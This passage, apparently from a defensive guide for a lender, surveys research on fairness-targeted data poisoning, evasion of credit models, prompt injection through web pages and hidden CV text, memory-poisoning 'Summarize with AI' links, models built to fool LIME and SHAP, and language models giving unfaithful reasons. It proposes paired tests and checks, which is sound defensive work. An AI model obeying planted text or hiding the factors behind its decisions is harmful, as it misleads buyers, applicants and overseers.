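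Chan and Tong also prove that an attacker with unlimited poisoned data can force a naive Bayes model to decide by group alone. The proof does not cover the other three types of model in their experiments or estimate how much damage a small amount of poisoned data would do. The 0.3-point result on COMPAS is therefore more useful than the proof to a lender that uses logistic regression.

### When several firms train one model together

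Poisoning is harder to investigate when the false records belong to another company. For example, several lenders may want to build a joint model without showing one another their customers' data. With federated learning, each lender trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the combined model for another round, but nobody outside a lender can inspect that lender's loan records.

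Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, simulated ten participants, one of which trained its copy of the model to be as unfair as possible while keeping it accurate. On the Adult dataset, the joint model's statistical parity difference rose from 37.1 to 44.3 points, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.8% to 72.4%. With two hostile participants, the difference reached 49.8 points. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, one hostile participant increased the difference from 10.8 to 12.9 points, and two increased it to 20.1.

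Servers can use averaging rules that discard unusual contributions or give them less weight. These rules limited the harm on Adult but did not stop it. Under one that drops the most extreme values before averaging, the gap still rose from 37.5 to 41.4 points. The gap was much smaller under FairTrade, a method that has each participant balance fairness against accuracy during training. One hostile participant raised it from 2.0 to 4.9 points.

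The paper's headline figure, an increase in bias of up to 90%, needs care because it corresponds to a case in which the gap under FairTrade grew from 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, with the increase expressed as a share of the final gap. The result in the more realistic set-up deserves more attention. When Kasyap and colleagues gave each participant a different kind of population, as regional banks would have, one hostile participant nearly doubled the gap under ordinary averaging, from 31.4 to 59.1 points. But accuracy fell by almost 13 points, which made the attack much easier to notice.

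*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence that gives a participant less influence the more unfair its model is. Each participant reports the gap in true positive rates between its groups as a number from 0 to 1. The server subtracts that number from a constant slightly above 1, such as 1.01, and assigns influence in proportion to the results.

Suppose three lenders train a model together. Two are honest and report gaps of 0.10, while the hostile one reports 0.60. Subtracting each gap from 1.01 gives weights of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.41, so the hostile lender gets 18% of the influence instead of a third. If the honest lenders' models are badly biased, with gaps of 0.60, and the hostile lender's gap is 0.50, the weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.51. The hostile lender then gets 38% of the influence because its model is slightly less unfair than the others.

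Trivedi and colleagues found both patterns when they ran the defence with three participants, one of them hostile. On a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, a hostile participant whose accuracy was within about half a point of normal lost 41% of its influence. A more aggressive one, 3.8 points below normal, lost 54%. On the Adult dataset, the hostile participant got slightly more than an equal share of influence (33.5% to 34.3%) at three of the four attack strengths they tried, because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that it did not stand out. But its accuracy in those runs was 6 to 24 points below normal, so checking each participant's accuracy would probably have exposed it.

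Reducing an attacker's influence did not necessarily make the result fair. On the Taiwanese data, under the strongest attack, the honest participants' models still had gaps of 0.41 to 0.54 whichever averaging rule the server used. The defence also depends on participants reporting their own gaps truthfully, and a hostile firm has an incentive to lie. The researchers did not test Fairis against FairTrade, which they call the strongest published alternative, and they describe that comparison as the most important experiment missing from their paper.

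Truthful reports can also mislead. For example, one lender might have 99 good borrowers from group A and one from group B, and the joint model approves them all. Another has one good borrower from A and 99 from B, and the model refuses them all. Each lender reports a gap of 0 between the two groups' approval rates for good borrowers. Across both lenders, the model approves 99% of A's good borrowers and 1% of B's, a gap of 0.98. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a computer-checked example with the same pooled gap. Lenders that train together need a shared test on the combined population, because none of them can detect the problem from its own customers alone.

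### Checking the loan table before release

The lender in the running example trains its model alone, so it can inspect every record. Running five checks in order gives it a reasonable chance of catching poisoned data before it uses a new model on applicants. None of the studies above tested the whole sequence, and each check has gaps that the others only partly cover.

The lender should first establish where each batch of records came from and which accounts have changed it since the last approved training run. It can compare the older part of the loan table with a stored copy, then check a sample of altered outcomes against the payment ledger. If the table records a default and the ledger shows 36 payments on time, somebody has to explain the difference. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from several security agencies, includes similar steps, such as verifying that sources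 are reliable and maintaining data integrity, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

The check should extend to software and to other models that feed this one. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) describes provenance as a map that an investigator can follow from the original data to a prediction or back again. If the credit bureau's files include a risk score, the map should include the model that produced it. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that a company may also download a model that someone has already poisoned, and recommends digitally signed models as one protection.

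Provenance checks miss false data that arrive through a proper channel. A signature on the bureau's monthly file proves that the bureau sent it, but the defaults listed in it may still be wrong. The lender also cannot trace changes made before it started keeping logs.

In lending data, a label records whether a past loan was repaid or defaulted. The lender should calculate the share of loans labeled as repaid for each group within each data source, because overall totals can hide changes within groups. For instance, the anchoring attacks in Chan and Tong's comparison added good outcomes to one group and bad outcomes to the other, but left the overall proportions of good and bad outcomes unchanged.

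Suppose the loan table has three sources and the newly trained model's approval rates differ by 12 points between the groups. The last column below is for the next check.

| Source | Group A's loans repaid | Group B's loans repaid | Approval gap after retraining without this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's branches | 86% | 84% | 11.5 points |
| Brokers | 83% | 81% | 12.2 points |
| Loans bought from another firm | 85% | 68% | 6.4 points |

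The difference in repayment is 17 points in the purchased loans, compared with 2 in the other sources. There may be an innocent reason, as the firm that sold the loans might have charged group B higher interest, which would have caused more defaults. The lender would need to read some of the files to find out.

This check can miss an attack that alters inputs but not outcomes, as the most effective attack by Van and colleagues did. It also has the weakness that Trivedi and colleagues found on Adult, because a poisoned source will not look unusual if all the honest ones are biased too. Deleting every unusual record does not solve this, because genuine records from a small group can also look unusual, and *Like Oil and Water* (2025) warns that defences against poisoning may conflict with methods that protect small groups.

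**Retraining without each source.** The lender retrains the model several times, leaving out one source each time and keeping every other setting the same, and measures the gaps on one fixed test set. In the table, leaving out the branches or the brokers hardly changes the approval gap, but leaving out the purchased loans cuts it from 12 points to 6.4. Those loans cause much of the gap, whether through tampering, the seller's old prejudices or some real difference between the borrowers.

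Defenders have long used a version of this idea, rejecting data that make a model perform worse. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) discusses that approach and warns that data-cleaning methods often assume corrupt records will affect performance on a test set, which may not be true of poison. The lender should therefore compare gaps between groups as well as accuracy. It should also repeat the exercise on random samples of the table to learn how much the gaps vary by chance. If they often move by 2 points when the lender removes records at random, a 2-point change after dropping a source is weak evidence that the source introduced bias.

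Leaving out one source at a time can miss poisoning that affects two sources. If the data from the brokers and the purchased loans both contained the same false pattern, the model would still learn it after the lender removed either one, so neither would look responsible. Leaving out pairs of sources addresses this but requires more training runs. With six sources, the lender would train the model six times with one source left out and 15 times with two left out. That is manageable for a credit model that trains in minutes, but it would take a lot of computing for a large language model. If an insider may have edited a few records in every source, the lender can group records by the account that last changed them, or by the week of the change, and leave out one group at a time.

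If one source supplies most of group B's records, removing it leaves the model with too little information about B, and that alone may change the gap. The lender can test this by removing the same number of B's records at random and comparing the results.

The lender also needs a protected clean set of test records that the attacker could not have changed. These should be past loans whose outcomes staff have verified against the payment ledger. The people and programs that can write to the training table should have no access to these records, and the lender never trains on them. The lender measures each new model's approval rates, error rates and equalised odds difference on this set, for the main groups and for combinations such as older women in group B.

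The test set has to contain enough people from each group. If it has 50 people from group B and the true error rate is 15%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from about 5% to 25% by chance, so the lender could not reliably detect the rise from 15% to 25% in the opening example. With 400 people, the range narrows to roughly 11.5% to 18.5%, and the lender could easily detect the same rise. Few lenders will have 400 verified records for every combination of age, sex and ethnicity. The clusters that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had only a few dozen members each, so an ordinary-sized test set might include hardly any of them.

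Like other repayment data, clean test records leave out the people the lender declined and may reflect past discrimination. A backdoor can pass the test because the records don't contain the attacker's chosen pattern. An attacker who obtains a copy of the records can try different sets of poisoned data until one passes, which is close to how Chan and Tong's method chooses among its candidates. Few people should be able to read the records, and the lender should replace some of them regularly.

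**Holding back release.** The lender should decide before training how much worsening in the bias measures it will accept. For example, if the approval gap or the equalised odds difference on the clean set worsens by more than 3 points, it might keep the current model in service until someone finds out why. Setting the limit in advance matters because a new model usually has some advantage, such as better overall accuracy, and staff who want to release it can easily find a reason to accept a wider gap.

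A patient attacker could stay below the limit. If the gap grows by 2 points at each quarterly retraining, every model passes, and after a year the gap is 8 points wider. The lender can prevent this by comparing each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. The older model needs checking too, since the comparison won't reveal a gap that was there from the start. Some poisoned data will still get through these checks, so the lender also needs alarms after release to catch it. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can rule out attacks on small subgroups for some kinds of model, including nearest neighbours. A model that passes all five checks may therefore still treat some applicants unfairly because of false records.

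## Testing for bias and errors caused by hostile inputs

Accurate training data does not protect the lender from false or hostile inputs to the finished model. A credit model trained on accurate loan records will still approve a borrower who cannot repay if the application contains enough false information, and the purchasing assistant may recommend a poor supplier because of one line on a web page. To test for either problem, the lender has to deliberately alter inputs and measure how the outputs change.

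### Which fields an applicant can change

An applicant evades the credit model by making an application look better without becoming any more likely to repay. How easy that is depends on where each field comes from. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, point out that an attacker may influence self-reported fields but cannot freely modify credit-bureau records, internal risk scores or account history. For the lender, the main fields might look like this:

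| Field | What a dishonest applicant could do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Inflate the figure or forge a payslip | Tax or payroll records |
| Loan purpose | Tick a different box | Usually nothing |
| Address | Give a relative's address | The bureau's address history |
| Card balances | Pay off a card just before applying, with money borrowed from a friend | Bank statements, if someone reads them closely |
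| Past defaults | Very little, without a false identity | The bureau's file |

A change to a loan application that changes the model's decision is not always an attack, because the correct decision may have changed too. An applicant who pays off a card from savings becomes a safer borrower, so the model is right to approve the loan. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which the alteration makes the applicant riskier and a lender would be right to reject the application. The tester therefore needs to know the correct decision for both the original and the altered application.

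The altered applications must also be possible. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, so software that changes one of these figures alone produces a record that the lender's systems would reject. Many testers generate alterations freely and discard the impossible ones afterwards. When Zeng and colleagues did this with data from Lending Club, a US online lender, an average of only 3.7 altered records were both valid and able to change the model's prediction. They then built the rules into the attack and let it change only fields a borrower controls. With the same limit on the size of each change, it produced an average of 2,832.3 successful records. A team that used only the filtering method would have reported that the model was almost impossible to fool.

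### How evasion hides in the accuracy figure

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, measured the damage from attacks using 396,030 Lending Club loans. They altered only six fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. Most of their attacks were designed to make people who would default look like people who would repay. For each model, the table shows the attack of this type that hid the most defaulters. The transformer is the kind of network used in language models, adapted here for tabular data.

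| Model | Inputs | Overall accuracy | Defaulters identified | Good borrowers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 82.3% | 75.8% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression | Altered | 78.4% | 56.2% | 83.9% |
| Neural network | Original | 81.5% | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Neural network | Altered | 80.0% | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| Transformer | Original | 82.4% | 75.9% | 84.0% |
| Transformer | Altered | 77.4% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

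The attack cut the share of defaulters the transformer caught from three-quarters to half, but its accuracy fell by only 5 points. Because only about a fifth of the loans ended in default, overall accuracy greatly understated the damage, as it did for group B after the loan table was poisoned. Of the roughly 12,300 defaulters in the transformer's test data, it would have missed about 3,100 more under attack.

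These results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the simulated attacker knew the model's internal workings, which few brokers do, and could alter card balances, which a lender normally gets from the bureau. Niewzwaag and colleagues call the attacks stylised. Their figures do show that a lender that tracks only accuracy could miss a large rise in bad loans.

Neither study compared groups. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, reports that attacks on a credit model widened gaps in error rates between sensitive groups, but gives no figures, so the lender will have to measure this itself. It can take verified past applications that deserved refusal, make the same plausible alterations to each, and count the new approvals separately for group A and group B. The same alteration may succeed more often in one group. The credit model is a fixed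 formula, so one run per application is enough.

### Attacks on confidence and speed

An attacker can also do damage by manipulating a model's confidence scores without changing its predicted labels, which *The Confidence Trap* (2026) calls a calibration attack. Suppose the lender automatically approves applications when the model is at least 90% confident of repayment and sends the rest to a loan officer. Falsely raising a score can get a doubtful application approved without review, while falsely lowering scores can send officers hundreds of sound applications and make honest customers wait longer.

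Ordinary evasion attacks can also make a model's confidence scores less reliable as a side effect. In Baviskar's experiment, small changes to the inputs raised calibration error from 0.045 to 0.081 and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%.

Attacks can also waste people's time. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes inputs that set off an attack detector while the underlying classifier keeps giving correct answers. Staff investigate, find nothing wrong, and gradually stop trusting the detector.

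Attacks on availability usually try to use up computing time. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks flood a system with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which one normal-looking request makes a model do far more work than usual. Limits on the number or size of requests often fail to stop these attacks. The delayed answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only the quality of answers may not detect the attack.

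An attacker can do little to increase the workload of the lender's credit model, because every application needs about the same amount of calculation. The assistant that summarises bank statements is more exposed, because a language model's workload depends on how much text it generates. Gu and colleagues cite a report that a single harmless-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

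Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 statements a month at 20 seconds each, or about 56 hours of work. If 200 of those statements contain text that stretches the job to 15 minutes, that 2 per cent takes 50 hours and nearly doubles the workload. The effect on customers depends on spare capacity, time limits and how the lender handles late results. If the lender's software treats an unread statement as a missing document and declines the application, the delay causes a wrong refusal. If one group has to upload statements more often because the bureau holds less information on its members, that group will receive more of those refusals. The tester should therefore record response times and time-outs by group, along with the decisions.

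### How a document becomes an instruction

When a buyer asks the purchasing assistant for office chairs, its software searches the web and downloads several pages. It combines their text with the software firm's standing instructions and the buyer's request in one long input, and the model generates its answer from all of it. Developers can label the web content and train the model to give it less authority, but the labels do not stop the model from following an instruction that a seller wrote.

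Extraction also removes the visual cues that a person would rely on. For example, white text on a white background or text one point high in a CV or supplier's brochure reaches the model as ordinary text. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on CV screening, treats all these hiding techniques as ways to get untrusted text into the channel that carries instructions. It notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications built on language models.

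A false statement, such as a claim that a chair has passed a safety test, may mislead an AI system just as well as a hostile command, and a search for suspicious commands would miss it. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on four fast decision models, which choose an action without first writing out any reasoning. They built 1,440 simple web tasks, such as comparing two numbers or working out a percentage, and made three versions of each page: one clean, one with a comment asserting a false answer, and one with a comment that misstated what the figures meant. Everything else on the page stayed the same, including the correct figures.

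The models answered 91.0% of the clean tasks correctly on average. In 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two comments led to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Average calibration error rose from 2.6% to about 36%. In six of the eight model-attack combinations, most wrong answers came with at least 80% confidence. A company that let such a model act alone only when it was confident would have gained little protection. The tasks were artificial, but they resemble the price and discount comparisons used in purchasing decisions.

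### Why memory makes the effect last

An instruction on a web page normally affects only the session in which the model reads that page. But if the assistant saves the instruction as a note, its software will add the note to inputs in later sessions, often as if it were the user's own preference. A buyer who asks about printers in June has little reason to connect the answer with an article about chairs that the assistant read in April.

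In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant such notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, the researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were already available.

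The seller profits only if someone clicks the link, the assistant saves the note, the note changes a later recommendation, and a buyer acts on it. Microsoft's count shows that companies tried this. The researchers also demonstrated, using a fictional website, that a note could enter an assistant's memory. They did not measure how many users' assistants had saved one, or compare recommendations before and after an assistant did so. Their example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is hypothetical. They say that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

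Later accounts have blurred these distinctions. The AI-generated summary of the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the prompts to over 50 companies. The entry also classes the matter as an incident in which harm occurred, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked real attempts. To find out whether its own purchases have changed, a lender needs to inspect its assistant's saved notes and run a test.

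### Hidden text in job applications

The best field evidence on hidden text comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The study's detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden data, such as lists of skills or copied job requirements, rather than instructions to the model. Applicants were already hiding such data in 2019, probably to fool keyword searches. In the longer-running of the study's two datasets, the share of CVs flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% in the years to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

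Zhang and colleagues call their estimate that 1% of CVs contain hidden text a conservative lower bound, but their own checks show that the true rate could be lower or higher. About 14% of the detector's alarms were false, and removing them would lower the estimate to roughly 0.9%. They also read 100 of the CVs that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to 3% among cleared CVs, so the detectors could have missed more cases than they caught.

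The study does not show whether hidden text helped anyone get a job, because the CVs came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to attack live systems. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect on rankings under controlled conditions. They asked two language models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, with and without an extra sentence in one CV. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first. They ran 100 rounds, shuffling the CVs each time.

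When all ten candidates were equally qualified, the extra sentence had these effects:

| Model | Added sentence | Average rise in rank | Rounds in which the candidate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 places | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 places | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 places | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 places | 59.7% |

In another test, five candidates had ten years' experience and the other five had five years'. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an instruction in a less experienced candidate's CV raised that candidate by 6.5 places on average. Even a candidate who started last would finish between third and fourth after such a rise, ahead of at least two of the more experienced candidates. Baxi and colleagues' statement that weaker candidates could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones therefore seems too mild. The advantage shrank as more candidates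 used the trick and almost disappeared once about 80% did.

The size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere, because both models were well behind the leaders by late 2026 and the experiment used only one job description and a ranking of ten people. The experiment does show that one sentence with no new qualifications can change a ranking. It also suggests that applicants who cheat gain most when nearly everyone else is honest, which is the situation Zhang and colleagues found. Neither team measured whether the honest applicants who lost places came disproportionately from one protected group, so an employer would need to check that separately.

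### How an attacker can use bias that already exists

A model that already treats groups differently can be much easier to attack. The lender's simplified score from earlier was 0.5 × income + 0.3 × area, where the weight on area may partly penalise people for belonging to group B. Suppose a broker discovers this and submits a client's application with a relative's address in a neighbourhood rated two units higher. This raises the score by 0.6, the same as 1.2 extra units of income would. Faking the income would take a forged payslip, but faking the address might take only a redirected letter. Honest applicants in group B's neighbourhoods still get lower scores because of the same weight on area.

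The broker has not changed the training data or the model, so a complete history of changes to both would show nothing wrong. The weakness remains until someone retrains the model. Purchasing assistants have a similar problem if, as Mills suggested, they favour firms whose websites have many structured signals of authority. A seller can copy those signals without hiding any instructions.

In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (October 2026), Cerreta and Costa took the idea further by using a deployed model for a task its owner never intended. The model was a commercial classifier that labels images as normal or "not safe for work". The researchers could submit images and read the scores, but could not see or alter the model. They ran an automated search for a visual filter that, applied to photographs of faces, would make the classifier tend to give one label to one demographic group and the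 other label to another. They used about 7,000 faces for the search and tested the resulting filters on faces they had held back.

Filters from three runs distinguished Black from white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the three filters raised accuracy only to 87%. Accuracy was lower for age (25 and under against over 25) and for gender, between 64% and 66%. Each search took about five hours and up to 26 million queries, so limiting queries per customer should make the attack much harder, although the researchers did not test this.

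It is unclear how much this result depends on unfair bias. Cerreta and Costa used the same method to make a handwritten-digit classifier distinguish the letters A and B with 96% accuracy, and that model had no demographic bias to exploit. A classifier may respond to visual differences between groups without treating either group worse in its normal task. But in all 12 runs on ethnicity, the search assigned white faces to "not safe for work". If the classifier had no tendency in either direction, the assignments should have been divided more evenly. The researchers treat this as a reason to investigate the training data, not as proof of bias.

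For the lender, the practical risk is an online quote tool that returns an exact score. Someone could submit thousands of invented applications, learn which details lower the score, and use the results to coach clients or to identify people likely to belong to group B. Ordinary fairness tests would help the lender find these patterns before an outsider does.

### A paired test for the purchasing assistant

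The lender can measure hostile text directly by giving the assistant the same request with and without it. Li and colleagues' three versions of each page provide a good model, because nothing differs between them except the comment. The purchasing test should run on an isolated copy of the assistant that cannot place orders or contact suppliers, and it could go as follows:

1. Write about 100 varied purchasing requests. For each, save a set of supplier pages with known prices and delivery dates, so that the best offer is clear in advance.
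2. Add a supplier, Firm X, that never has the best offer. Prepare two copies of its page, one with harmless extra text and one with hostile text of about the same length.
3. Start every run with an empty memory and keep the model version, instructions and order of pages the same within each pair.
4. Run each request with the harmless page twice and with the hostile page once. The two harmless runs show how much the answers vary by chance.
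5. Record which supplier comes first, how far the others move, any wrong price or delivery date, and whether small suppliers lose more often than large ones. Score the ranking, since the written reasons may sound persuasive whichever supplier wins.

Suppose 100 requests produce these results:

| | Harmless text | Harmless text, repeated | Hostile text | Change caused by hostile text (95% range) |
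|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X comes first | 12 | 11 | 32 | +20 points (10 to 30) |
| Answer contains a wrong price or date | 5 | 6 | 11 | +6 points (0 to 12) |

The range for Firm X is calculated from the requests where the two versions gave different results. Firm X came first only with the hostile text in 24 requests, and only with the harmless text in 4. The difference is (24 − 4) ÷ 100, or 20 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is √(24 + 4 − 20² ÷ 100) ÷ 100, or about 4.9 points. Adding and subtracting roughly two standard errors gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

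The hostile text clearly works, although the size of its effect is uncertain. The two harmless runs differed by only one point overall, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a rise of 20. The evidence on wrong prices is weaker because the range extends to zero. The lender should run more requests before deciding whether the text also causes factual errors.

Now suppose the best offer came from a small supplier in half the requests and a large one in the other half. Among the 50 requests with a small supplier, Firm X gained first place in 17 and lost it in 2, a net rise of 30 percentage points. Among the 50 with a large supplier, it gained 7 and lost 2, a net rise of 10 points. The attack appears to hurt small suppliers more, by 20 points, but the 95% range for that difference runs from about 1 to 39. A test large enough to detect the attack can still be too small to measure precisely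 how its effect differs between groups. With 400 requests, the range would be about half as wide.

Running 10 requests 40 times each also produces 400 answers, but staff learn little from them about how the assistant handles other purchases. If staff can write only 20 requests, they should average the repeated runs for each one and treat the results as 20 observations. The same design works for CV screening. Equally qualified candidates from different groups replace the suppliers, and staff put the hidden sentence in a different candidate's CV each time.

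An assistant that keeps memory between sessions needs a longer version of the test. The tester lets the assistant read the hostile page in one session, removes the page, and makes an unrelated purchasing request in a new session. The tester then repeats these steps with a second copy of the assistant, but clears its memory between sessions. If Firm X does better only with the copy that kept its memory, a saved note is probably the cause, and the tester can look for it among the stored notes.

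A good result applies only to the attacks and configuration tested. Li and colleagues compared two versions of one OpenAI model on 48 tasks. The fast version answered 38.5% of the poisoned pages correctly and took 0.29 seconds on average. The version that first wrote a short chain of reasoning answered 95.8% correctly but took 1.94 seconds. The lender's software firm could switch to the faster version to save money, and its customers might notice only the quicker responses. The lender should therefore require notice of such changes and repeat the test before buyers use the new version.

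## Checking whether explanations can be trusted

The lender can leave the assistant's written reasons out of the purchasing test, but it can't ignore explanations in its loan business. Officers use feature attributions to review the credit model's decisions, and refused applicants receive reasons in a letter. An explanation should be faithful to what produced the decision. It should be stable, so that two nearly identical applicants who get the same decision get nearly the same reasons. It should also help an officer notice when the model is wrong.

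An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. If software attributed every refusal to low income, its explanations would be perfectly stable but often wrong. A faithful list of forty weighted inputs may be useless to an officer with three minutes per file. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility to people do not necessarily go together. It adds that people cannot confidently tell whether an odd explanation is the fault of the explanation method or the model. For example, if "loan purpose" tops the list for a refusal, an officer may dismiss it as a glitch when the model did refuse the loan for that reason.

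### How LIME and SHAP query a model

LIME and SHAP submit altered copies of an application to a model and record how the score changes, so they do not need access to the model's internals. LIME makes its copies by adding random noise to the applicant's details, then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The general-purpose version of SHAP replaces many different combinations of the applicant's details with details from other people in a reference group.

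Many of the copies describe people who could not exist. If the applicant is 23 and the reference group includes a 58-year-old, SHAP may have the model score a 23-year-old with 30 years of borrowing history. LIME may change a monthly instalment without changing the loan amount. The model learned from real applicants, so its scores for such records may be close to arbitrary, yet they help determine the explanation a real applicant receives.

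*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide its reliance on a protected characteristic. A supplier could use the same technique to hide a defect.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that multiplies LIME's value for each input by SHAP's. The deception depends on how well the dishonest model distinguishes the explanation method's queries from real cases, measured here by an F1 score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed queries and false alarms. On the COMPAS data about Florida offenders, SHAP's explanations deteriorated gradually from a score of about 0.5, while LIME's failed abruptly above about 0.75. The combined method's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

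The defence therefore helps less as the deception improves. Chauhan and colleagues did not test it against a model built to fool the combination, or check whether it explains models not built to deceive as well as LIME or SHAP does alone. Multiplication also discards information. If one method gives an input a value of zero, the product is zero whatever value the other gives. Two negative values give a positive product, so if SHAP gave low income −1.0 and LIME gave it −0.4, the result would be +0.4, as if low income had helped the applicant. The lender would learn more by running both methods and investigating where they disagree.

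### Explanations that change while the decision does not

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP both choose their altered copies at random, so running either one twice on the same applicant gives slightly different explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this variation and compared it with the effect of a routine data choice, replacing exact ages with age bands. Patel trained a model to predict income classes from the Adult census data, then kept the model unchanged and explained the same 120 predictions using each of six sets of age bands.

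Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a large change in SHAP's value for age. Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences that came from running SHAP again. Only 0.8% to 5.8% of people moved to a different predicted class. SHAP's ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP between repeated runs. With four of the six sets of bands, LIME's value for age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on the original data.

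With three bands, the age that reached the model was off by 6.4 years on average, so SHAP was explaining a different input and was not necessarily wrong. But a reader who did not know about the bands would draw a different conclusion about how important age was. Patel notes that earlier researchers warned that someone could use such choices to make a discriminatory model look neutral. The lender should therefore record how it prepares each input, and rely more on SHAP's ranking than on the exact values.

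Deliberate changes to an input can alter an explanation more than random noise does. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) blended faint traces of one photograph into another to change the explanation while keeping the predicted class the same. Their simulated attacker could obtain the model's predictions and explanations but could not see or alter its internal workings. In one mild setting, on a transformer-based image classifier, the explanation changed by 72% of its original total size, while the model's confidence in its answer moved by about 1 percentage point on average. Random noise of matching strength changed the explanation by 32%.

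The attack worked less well on an older type of classifier. When it altered the fewest features, it changed the explanation by 11.5%, less than the 15.1% change caused by plain noise. That result is stronger evidence that the explanations were fragile than that the attacker was skilled. Pesce and colleagues tested only images, where small changes can be hidden among thousands of pixels. A loan application has far fewer fields, and the credit bureau supplies some of them. The attack also requires access to explanations, so the lender has some control over who could attempt it.

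### Reasons written by a language model

The lender's document assistant can give a misleading explanation of why it called an applicant's income unstable in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. The assistant's explanation would be incomplete if it mentioned only irregular wages when the applicant's surname had affected the summary. It would be unsound if it cited gambling payments that had made no difference.

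*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models gave incomplete reasons for their decisions. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since superseded. One of the three tasks used 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The researchers produced two versions of an application that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about religion, and compared the model's decisions. They classed a factor as hidden if it shifted approvals by more than chance could explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

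Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing sex as a reason. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

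These effects are small. A shift of 3.7 points is about 93 applications in 2,500, and the model's decision on most applications did not depend on religion. The software that wrote the paired versions sometimes changed more than it should have, and the researchers' quality check discarded 42% of the factors they considered testing. A hidden factor is also not always unfair. But when Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the method detected 85% of the planted biases.

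Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found evidence of unsound reasons. They gave four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to an ethnic minority. The other substituted a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, but kept the applicant's finances the same. The models chose their reasons for refusal from a standard list of nine.

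A model adapted for finance cited credit history when refusing applications, although none of them contained one. Among applications it refused in both the Black-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions, it cited credit history in 52.6% of cases for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched white neighbourhoods. Only the neighbourhood could explain this difference.

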